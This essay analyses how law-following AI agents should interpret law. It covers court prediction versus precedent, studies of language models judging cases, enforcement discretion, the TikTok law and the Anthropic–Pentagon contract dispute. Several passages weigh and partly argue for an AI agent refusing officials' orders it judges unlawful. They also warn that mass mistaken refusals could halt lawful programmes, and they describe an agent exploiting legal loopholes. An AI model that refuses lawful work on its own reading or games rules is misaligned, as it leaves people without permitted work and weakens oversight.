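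Hernandez Delgado sees a dilemma between following the letter of the law and following its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", which satisfies the words but defeats their purpose. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find tricks that people might never notice. But an agent that follows the spirit of the law needs moral and social judgment, so Hernandez Delgado argues that the project turns back into aligning AI with values.

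"Collapses" seems too strong, because an agent can ask why Congress banned debris in wildlife preserves without deciding whether the country's immigration policy is just. The criticism is more persuasive when opposing factions supported a statute for different reasons.

Caputo would probably expect values to matter here. He compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents, because both supply patterns to extend to new situations. Developers already use written principles and collections of past cases to choose between extensions that fit those patterns equally well, and he thinks they could choose better by learning from legal theorists, including Dworkin. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues add that a developer's own rules are also vague, because all rules in ordinary language are, but that law at least has precedents, canons and settled procedures for dealing with vagueness. This is a fair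 reply to anyone who prefers a company's rules, but it leaves open which legal method the company should choose.

### A dismissal in January 2026

Suppose that in January 2026 a White House official tells an AI agent to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging neglect or misconduct. *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent protecting commissioners from such dismissals, still stands, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided *Slaughter*. The agent's answer depends on whether it has been instructed to predict what courts will do or to interpret the law itself.

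| Standard | Is the dismissal lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow standing precedent | No | The Court upheld the same protection in 1935 |
| Predict a trial or appeals court | No | Those courts have to apply the precedent |
| Predict the Supreme Court | Probably yes | The Court has repeatedly narrowed the precedent and has let Slaughter's dismissal take effect |
| Originalist reading, if Roberts is right about the history | Yes | The Constitution gives the president the whole executive power, including removal |
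| Originalist reading, if Sotomayor is right about the history | No | The founders did not stop Congress from setting conditions on removal |

An agent told to predict courts would still need to know which court to predict, and an originalist agent would need to know which account of the debates of 1789 to believe.

The justices ruled for the president in June, so an agent that predicted in January that they would do so would have been right, but it could not have been certain. Suppose it put the chance at 80%. If it went ahead whenever it was 80% confident, and its estimates were accurate, one in five of those actions would turn out to be illegal.

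O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take such risks, but they don't say how large a risk is acceptable. It would make sense for the agent to consider how much a mistake would hurt the people affected, because an agent that considered only the harm to its user would be a henchman again. It would then take less risk with a prisoner's sight, which he cannot get back, than with a commissioner's job, since she can sue for her pay if the president wrongly dismisses her.

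The agent could have made this forecast without considering anyone's politics, because the Court's opinions and its interim order both pointed to that outcome. The party-spending case, which the Court decided a day after Slaughter's, would have been harder to forecast this way, because one of the best clues was the change of justices since 2001. An agent that had to disregard appointments could not have used that clue.

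### Should an AI leave overruling to the Supreme Court?

The lower courts that ruled for Slaughter were following an established rule. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), an appeals court had declined to apply a 1953 precedent on arbitration between investors and brokers because later decisions had undermined it. The Supreme Court agreed that the precedent was wrong and overruled it. But it said that the appeals court, which had in effect predicted this outcome correctly, should have followed the precedent and left the overruling to the justices.

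There are good reasons for an AI to copy this rule. A precedent is public, so it is easier to check whether the agent is following it than to check a forecast. People whom the precedent protects stay protected until a court changes that. And a judge who abandons a precedent too early affects only her own cases, whereas thousands of agents could abandon it on the same day. Under this rule, the agent would not have dismissed the commissioner in January.

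But an agent's refusal can't be appealed the way a judge's ruling can. A party who loses because a trial judge applied a doubtful precedent can appeal and ask the Supreme Court to reconsider it. If an agent refuses to send a dismissal letter, no one is fired, and federal courts decide only actual disputes. The justices got the chance to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* because Trump had fired Slaughter despite that precedent. If agents did all the government's paperwork and never departed from precedent, some precedents might never be challenged.

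O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law probably needs some disobedience to develop. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues also warn that AI systems that never challenge entrenched readings of the law would create their own problems.

An agent could follow a modified rule under which it tells the official that the precedent forbids the dismissal and refuses to carry it out, but does not stop a human official from signing the letter and defending it in court. The question could still reach the justices, and an identifiable person would be responsible for raising it. This arrangement works only if people can still do the job without the agent. The modified rule also leaves open whether the agent should accept a contrary reading from the president's lawyers, who interpret the law for the executive branch.

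### Combining the standards

Designers don't have to use one standard for everything. They could give an agent a sequence of instructions:

1. Follow any standing precedent that directly covers the case.
2. If there is none, predict the highest court that could hear the case, using only published legal materials.
3. If no court is likely to hear it, follow the best interpretation of the law.
4. If the answer is close and a mistake would do serious harm, ask a human lawyer before acting.

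The last step has to be rare. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in their workshop report that an agent would lose much of its usefulness if it consulted a lawyer about every legal question.

The agent should also give reasons at every step. According to the workshop report, predicting judgments is useful but incomplete, because explanations play a crucial part in the legal system. Some researchers draw a legal argument as a graph that connects each conclusion to its premises and sources, so that readers can check each step. They have done this for American trade secret law and the rules about who owns a wild animal. A person whose application an agent has refused can dispute a premise in such a graph, but has little to dispute in a bare statement that a court would probably agree with the refusal.

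A simpler way to combine the two standards would be for the agent to refuse any act that is illegal under either one. This works for prohibitions, since an agent seldom violates one by doing nothing, but it fails where the law requires action. For example, an agent that administers disability benefits must pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else. If the two standards disagree about an applicant, the agent risks breaking the law whether it pays or refuses.

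### When one ruling reaches every agent

The court-prediction standard could give a single judge enormous influence. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a trial judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent in the country reads the law. Human officials, by contrast, hear about a new ruling at different times, and many wait to see whether other courts agree. People with money or power at stake would have more reason to pressure the judge. Even if she resisted, any mistake or eccentric theory of hers would have far wider effects than it does today.

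One proposal would send disputes about the law governing AI agents first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from the whole country. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because it is especially important that the public accept the rulings.

A random draw stops litigants from choosing a friendly judge, and a panel can outvote an eccentric one. Suppose 20% of trial judges hold an unusual view, and each judge votes independently. The view will have a majority on about 10% of random three-judge panels (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if 60% of judges hold a view, it will have a majority on about 65% of panels. Random panels therefore give little protection against an outlook that years of appointments have made common.

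If each party had appointed half the judges, about a quarter of the panels would consist entirely of one party's appointees. Cross and Tiller found that such panels are less likely to follow doctrine that conflicts with their policy preferences, so Congress might do better to require at least one appointee of each party on every panel. If the losing litigant can appeal to the Supreme Court, five justices could still change what every agent does.

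The best-interpretation standard would concentrate power in a different place. Kolt expects a "legal monoculture", in which developers build most agents on a handful of models, so that agents with different names and jobs share the same legal values and make the same mistakes. When many officials read a vague statute, their disagreements give courts different readings to compare, but copies of one model will mostly agree, whether or not they are right. Random panels of judges wouldn't solve this, though governments could reduce it by using models from several developers.

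Kolt also notes that AI systems increasingly help write the law they are supposed to follow. Some American federal judges have used them to research and draft opinions. If a judge relies on the same model as the agent trying to predict her, the agent is partly predicting its own output. Its forecasts will look accurate even if the model has misread the statute. Hart's objection that a judge cannot find out what the law is by predicting herself would then apply to the agent too.

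## How do AI models decide and predict cases?

Depending on which standard it follows, an agent must be able to forecast courts or apply legal sources well. Researchers have tested models on both skills, often with cases that human judges had already decided. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are older than the strongest models at the end of 2026. Results differ a great deal from one model to another.

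### A war-crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested whether judges respond more to precedent or to a defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

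Each judge received one of two real precedents, neither of them binding. One held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction, and the other held that it was necessary, which supported reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

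Law professors expected the precedent to affect the judges' decisions more than the defendant would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges upheld one man's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned either man's character. This fits Hutcheson's account of deciding hard cases by hunch. In Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), by contrast, 91 students from elite American law schools responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

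In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four versions of the same appeal, 25 times each. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the precedent supported doing so.

| Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4o was less likely to follow the precedent that supported reversal. The differences and effect sizes that Posner and Saran report imply that it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time with that precedent, compared with about 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased toward affirming the lower court.

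The experiment has other weaknesses. With 31 judges spread over four versions, chance can produce strange results, such as the judges upholding Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it. A judge might also treat remorse as evidence of what a defendant originally intended, which would make it legally relevant. GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for its input. And a hundred runs of one model measure how consistent that model is, so they are not equivalent to decisions by a hundred different judges.

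In a 2025 working paper, Posner and Saran report that they tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges. This may be because models learn about judging largely from what judges and commentators write. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner called this the "official story" of law. If judges never write that they felt sorry for a defendant, a model trained on their opinions has little chance to learn that their sympathy mattered.

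### Kansas or Nebraska?

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

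Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. Lawyers call a test like Wyoming's a rule and one like South Dakota's a standard. If the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming judge should have capped the damages and a South Dakota judge should not have. Other versions swapped Kansas and Nebraska or changed which friend was more sympathetic.

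Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same papers to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not work through a problem in steps before answering, and the gap was small. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

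The judges' score is close to chance. The published percentages imply that 9 of 28 judges applied the cap when the law required it, and 10 of 33 applied it when the law did not. The eight versions of the case went to groups of different sizes, and weighting each version equally raises the judges' score to 61%, which is still not statistically distinguishable from chance in a sample this small.

The judges' mistakes did follow a pattern, however. Only 31% of judges applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Klerman and Spamann had suggested that the judges were trying to do justice, and Posner and Saran develop this explanation. A judge who has just read a gruesome account of Parker's injuries may find it unfair to give her a third of what she lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The share of judges who applied the cap was 8 percentage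 points lower than the law required under Wyoming's rule and 17 points lower under South Dakota's standard. This is consistent with a standard leaving judges freer, though the evidence for a difference is weak.

### Error or discretion?

Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may not be errors. The phrase "most significant relationship" doesn't mention where the parties live, and Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota law requires a court to apply the law of the state where they live. A judge who chose the other state's law may have been using discretion the standard gave her. To that extent, GPT-5's perfect score measures its agreement with the experiment's designers.

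Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion. When the accident happened in Kansas and Parker was the sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied Kansas law. The group was very small, but unless they misread the papers, most of these judges put their own idea of fair compensation ahead of the rule.

Many realists would defend the judges. An early version of the GPT-4o study, which the federal bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, called it a strength that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. It also said that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because the model decided like a student. This second argument is weak, because experience could make judges better at most of their work and also more willing to ignore a precedent they dislike.

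Departing from a rule is easiest to justify when the rule produces a bad result that its makers did not foresee. The damages cap is meant to limit awards to badly injured people, so departing from it is harder to justify. A judge who avoids the cap by choosing another state's law replaces a legislature's policy with her own, and her opinion may not reveal this. The leniency toward Horvat is harder still to defend, since no judge gave a reason for it that anyone could examine. But judges do not treat all law this loosely. In the water-dispenser experiment, state judges showed no sign of favouring the side they sympathised with.

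The choice-of-law results also distinguish between deciding cases and predicting how judges will decide them, two skills a law-following agent might need. As forecasts of these 61 judges' decisions, GPT-5's answers would have been right 52% of the time. Always guessing "no cap", which takes no knowledge of the law, would have been right 69% of the time.

### Asking a model to predict judges

A model might forecast judges' decisions better if asked to do so. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran six experiments, which produced about 50,000 decisions, using short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular case. They compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

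The human participants balanced the law against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the rules when instructed to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected the human participants but had little effect on the models.

The models became somewhat less formalist when they were asked to predict judges' decisions rather than make their own, and when they were asked to consider how sympathetic the parties were. They were still far more rigid than people. An agent built on one of these models and told to predict what courts would do would therefore tend to overestimate how strictly judges apply rules. It might refuse to do something that a court would excuse, or do something harsh that a court would find a way to stop.

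Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This fits the perfect scores in the choice-of-law case, but models can be inconsistent on other questions. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win each of a series of invented disputes. Some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes.

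Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared criminal sentences from several models with the average sentence that human judges chose. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models can sentence more accurately. But suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their sentences differ from the average of 6 by 2.4 years on average, while a model that always gives 5 years differs by only one. If the right sentence was 3 years, the model's sentence and the judges' average are both too harsh.

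### Forecasting real rulings

Researchers could forecast Supreme Court decisions fairly well before language models existed. Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a statistical model's predictions for the 2002 term with those of a panel of legal experts. The model used six simple facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, and correctly predicted 75% of the results, while the experts correctly predicted 59%. The Court usually reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so a forecaster who always guessed reversal would have done nearly as well as the model.

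Some later figures are less impressive than they look. *DRAssist* (2025) cites a model that correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes, but that model used the other justices' votes in the same case, which aren't known in advance. It also cites a program that reached 75% on human rights cases in Europe by analysing words and short phrases in published judgments. A court that has already reached its decision may describe the facts in a way that supports it.

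Early language models had mixed results. According to *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 did better than chance at simulating Supreme Court rulings, and GPT-3 beat simpler methods on Chinese criminal cases. On European and Swiss cases, language models without special training did worse than programs trained for the task. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran cite tests on lawsuits about fiduciary duties, which people owe when they manage someone else's affairs. OpenAI's Curie model predicted 27% of the outcomes, GPT-3 73% and GPT-3.5 78%.

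A language model's training data may include the outcome of a published case, so the model can "predict" the result from memory. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how much difference this can make in another field. Four models forecast which cancer drug trials would stop early. The table gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen stopped trial as more likely to stop than a randomly chosen completed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

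| Model | Main test set | Outcomes after GPT-5.5's training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The later trials may have been harder to forecast, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Claude's training also ran later than GPT-5.5's, so Claude may already have seen some of these outcomes. Still, a figure such as 78% on published court cases could be much lower on new ones. To find out, researchers would have to score a current model only on rulings issued after its training ended. None of the language-model results on court cases above clearly comes from such a test.

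*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026) tests whether a model can predict how a particular judge voted in a case that split the court. The model gets a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, which covers fourteen questions and draws on her earlier opinions, but not her name or whether she was in the majority. The test uses one judge from each side of every case, so a model without the profile must score exactly 50%, even if it remembers who won. Anything above that comes from the profile. A model might still recognise a famous judge from her philosophy, but this design is close to what a law-following agent would need if it could use judges' published methods and not their party.

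The law can also change after a model's training ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked models about statutes that legislatures had amended since then, without letting them look anything up. ChatGPT-5.1 gave the correct outcome about 40% of the time, although many of the questions had only two possible answers, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models mostly applied the old provisions and seldom expressed doubt. A model trained before June 2026 could likewise still treat *Humphrey's Executor* as good law. An agent can avoid many of these errors by checking current sources before it acts.

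### Political lean

When the law leaves a question open, a model's answer has to come from something else in its training or instructions. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 40 models how they would vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. They placed the models and the justices on one ideological scale, using a method similar to Martin and Quinn's. Every model they placed was to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. GPT 5.4 Mini was among those closest to the centre, and a few small models were to the left of Jackson.

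This is weaker evidence of partisanship than it may seem. Most of the models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because so many of the Court's decisions are unanimous. The scale also puts Roberts to the right of Gorsuch and Barrett, though most observers would rank them differently. And the models had to pretend to be a justice and pick a side from a description of the case, whereas in the choice-of-law experiment GPT-5 had the full briefs and legal sources, and the law gave it more guidance.

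Aldahoul and colleagues traced the lean to tuning. Developers first train a model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers put survey questions about public policy to three models before and after tuning. Most of the answers were near the political centre before tuning, but afterwards all three models answered much like Americans who call themselves strong Democrats.

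In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight older models about 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The models' answers were generally closer to the opinions in large collections of training text than to public opinion. For one model whose training text is public, the correlation between its answers and the opinions in that text was 0.63.

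These findings are compatible, because tuning could move all of a model's answers the same distance to the left without changing which questions it answers most liberally, and such a shift would not affect a correlation. The lean comes from the writers whose text is in the training data and from a company's decisions about tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models were on average the most conservative, so the lean depends partly on which company made the model.

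Judges can bring these influences into court themselves. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not decide the case. Some judges hope that models can supply objective evidence of what words ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that judges still have to use discretion when they find ordinary meaning this way. For example, they have to choose a model and word the question, and either choice may change the answer.

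### Should you break the contract?

The models differ most on the question Holmes raised about contracts. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five AI systems in 2025. In each case, someone had promised to do something and then received a better offer. Breaking the promise would leave him better off even after he fully compensated the other side in damages. On Holmes's view, he may either keep the promise or break it and pay, but many other people think he should keep his word.

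When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, reports that every model correctly calculated the price at which a breach would become profitable, about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain their different advice.

The other side would receive full compensation, so GPT-5 was not recommending that anyone cheat. Its advice is also consistent with its perfect score in the choice-of-law case, because a model can apply every rule correctly and still have to take a position on whether a lawful but unwelcome act is a good idea. Designing an agent to refuse illegal acts would settle this question only if the law forbids the breach itself.

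Small changes in the situation also affected the advice. The models recommended breaking a contract more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, when it already fixed the sum payable for a breach. People react similarly, perhaps because putting a price on breach makes breach look like an option. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate of recommending breach by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1, lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and made no difference for GPT-5.

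Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice with more than one system. He also suggests that people who expect to rely on AI advice name a "model of record" in their contract. They would have to specify the exact version and prompt, because a company's next model may give different advice.

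## How much of the law is decided by those who enforce it?

Courts rule only on disputes that someone brings to them. Before that, a prosecutor, an agency or a president has usually decided how to interpret the law and whether to act on a breach of it. The realists' question about judges therefore applies to these officials too. They often publish no reasons, and courts seldom review their decisions not to act.

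### Enforcement discretion

Enforcement discretion is officials' power to choose which breaches of law to pursue. No government can pursue them all. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned in a 1940 speech that a prosecutor could pick someone he disliked and then search the statute books for an offence.

American courts mostly leave enforcement choices alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states had no standing to challenge the Biden administration's priorities for immigration arrests.

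The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Critics of broad non-enforcement add that England's Parliament outlawed the king's claimed power to suspend statutes in 1689. They argue that a president may decide which cases come first but may not tell a whole class of people to ignore a law. Defenders reply that setting priorities always means letting some people off, and that announcing the policy is fairer than keeping it secret.

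Federal marijuana enforcement shows how much can depend on such announcements. In 2013 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to leave alone most businesses that complied with state laws permitting marijuana. It withdrew that guidance in 2018, although Congress had not changed the federal ban.

An AI agent that applied the ban literally would have refused to order stock for a licensed Colorado dispensary throughout those years. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people dislike even for laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. It could also give rarely enforced rules an effect legislators never intended. They conclude that agents probably shouldn't follow many laws perfectly. But if an agent disregards every law that officials leave unenforced, officials can free it from a law by not enforcing that law.

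### Legal opinions that no court tests

When federal agencies are unsure what the law allows, they can ask the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Many of these opinions concern questions that courts will probably never decide. For example, the office has concluded that prosecutors cannot indict a sitting president. A prosecutor who follows that opinion won't bring a case that would let a judge reject it.

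The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also protects officials who rely on its advice, because the department is unlikely to prosecute them for doing what its own lawyers approved. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the office claimed that President George W. Bush could authorise the mass collection of telephone and internet records without warrants. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme. Their resistance was the first effective check on the office's reading of the law. The government later moved the programme under a statute and a special court, and Congress eventually ended it.

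Courts can also leave a question open after someone sues. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, a trial judge held that the executive had no authority to withhold foreign aid that Congress had appropriated. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, a divided appeals court then cancelled the judge's injunction because the aid recipients had no right to bring that claim.

 

### The TikTok law

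In April 2024 Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Starting January 19, 2025, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place.

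On January 20 President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, without making that certification. He extended the pause four times, finally to January 23, 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by supporting TikTok and that the government gave up any claim against them. She argued that the statute should not be read to interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs.

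The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each user who had access to TikTok because of a violation, so a company serving 50 million users risked up to $250 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that is an expected loss of $250 million, which gave Holmes's bad man a reason to be careful. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for almost four weeks, until the government gave them written assurances.

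If an app store had asked an AI for advice in March 2025, the answer would have depended on what the AI had been told to follow.

| Basis for the advice | May the store offer TikTok? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the statute | No | The deadline had passed without a valid extension |
| Predicted ruling on legality | Probably not | The Supreme Court had just upheld the law |
| Predicted ruling on penalties | Uncertain | A judge might find it unfair to punish a company that relied on the attorney general's letter |
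| Predicted enforcement | Yes | Only the attorney general could sue for the penalties, and she had promised not to |

The second and third rows show that an instruction to predict courts is incomplete, because a court could hold that the store broke the law and still refuse to fine it. The last row was also less secure than it looked, because the government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. A later attorney general could try to sue over conduct from 2025, and no court has decided whether Bondi could give up those claims.

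A good adviser would have told the store all of this. An agent running the store's servers would have had to either keep the app or remove it, and it should have removed it under either the court-prediction standard or a plain reading of the text. The attorney general's promise, like a pardon, did not make the conduct legal. Someone who accepted Bondi's constitutional argument would disagree, but her reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that gave the president a specific and limited power to delay.

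In January 2026 ByteDance transferred much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20%. Trump, who had declined to enforce the law, had already determined that the plan met its requirements, so here too the official responsible for enforcement made the first decision about what the law required. Critics doubted that the sale complied, because the statute bars continued cooperation over the algorithm that recommends videos and the new company licensed that algorithm from ByteDance.

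### Must a government AI accept the president's reading?

Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on February 18, 2025, requires all executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law in their official duties. They may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission.

Supporters of the order point out that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president. Agencies disagree about what statutes mean, and somebody has to settle the government's position. Attorneys general have issued legal opinions since 1789, and agencies have long treated them as binding. The order doesn't tell employees to disobey courts. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision that the president can fire most agency heads at will strengthens their case.

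Opponents reply that the duty to execute the laws faithfully assumes that laws have a meaning the president did not choose. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Court ordered the postmaster general to pay contractors a sum Congress had awarded them. It rejected the idea that the president's duty to see the laws executed includes a power to forbid their execution. Federal employees also swear an oath to the Constitution rather than to the president, and a statute protects most of them from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break the law.

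Both sides can be right about different situations. A tax agency can't function if each employee applies her own reading of the code, and a taxpayer who disagrees with the official reading can go to court. The argument for deferring to the official reading is much weaker when the people affected can't sue or won't find out in time to do so.

An AI agent should probably follow the same division. If it thinks the attorney general has chosen the worse of two reasonable readings, it should record its objection and carry on, because its confidence gives it no authority. It should refuse if a binding court decision has rejected the reading, or if the reading is plainly untenable and acting on it would do serious harm that no court could undo. O'Keefe and colleagues want government agents to follow the law by design partly because immunity, pardons and the state's greater resources weaken lawsuits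 and prosecutions. An agent that accepted every official interpretation would provide little protection where those remedies are weakest.

Scale makes it harder for an AI to choose between refusing and complying. If copies of one model do the work of 10,000 employees, a single mistaken refusal could stop a lawful programme everywhere. But if they all comply, nobody is left to threaten to resign, as Justice Department officials did over George W. Bush's surveillance programme.

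### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) disagreed over a contract term that raised the question of who decides what is lawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

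Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company believed that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so it was asking for limits beyond the law.

The government objected to a supplier having that power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer told an appeals court hearing in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" on lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the ruling against the government gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. Anthropic denied wanting to second-guess the military's decisions.

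Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use a statute that would compel it to provide its services as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

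| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
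| Notice | Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | A later chance to respond was enough |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, relied partly on the fact that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and had told the company "we are very close here". She also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court had a broader statute to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas read the Act to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. He said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with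 "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Roberts had used the surrounding words to interpret a phrase in much the same way in *Fischer*. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the president's party doesn't explain their disagreement.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

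The majority's reading could affect law-following AI directly. Suppose a developer trains an agent to refuse illegal orders, and the agent refuses an order that the department's lawyers consider legal. On that reading, the department could argue that the developer had designed the product to deny its function, even if the developer's motives were good. A draft rule for civilian agencies raises a similar problem. According to Lawfare, it would forbid AI systems from refusing certain work because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". A refusal based on law is arguably not discretionary, but the agency might reply that the contractor had chosen the wrong interpretation of the law.

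### Who would have decided what was lawful?

Suppose the department wanted Claude to combine location records bought from data brokers into profiles of millions of Americans. Under the "all lawful uses" term, the department's own lawyers would have decided first whether this was legal, and the attorney general could have given an opinion that bound them. The people profiled would probably not have known. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to monitor them.

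Under Anthropic's terms, the question would have been whether the profiles amounted to mass surveillance, which is also a matter of interpretation. Lin found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department would still have made the first decision, but Anthropic could have objected to a breach it learned about, even if the surveillance was legal.

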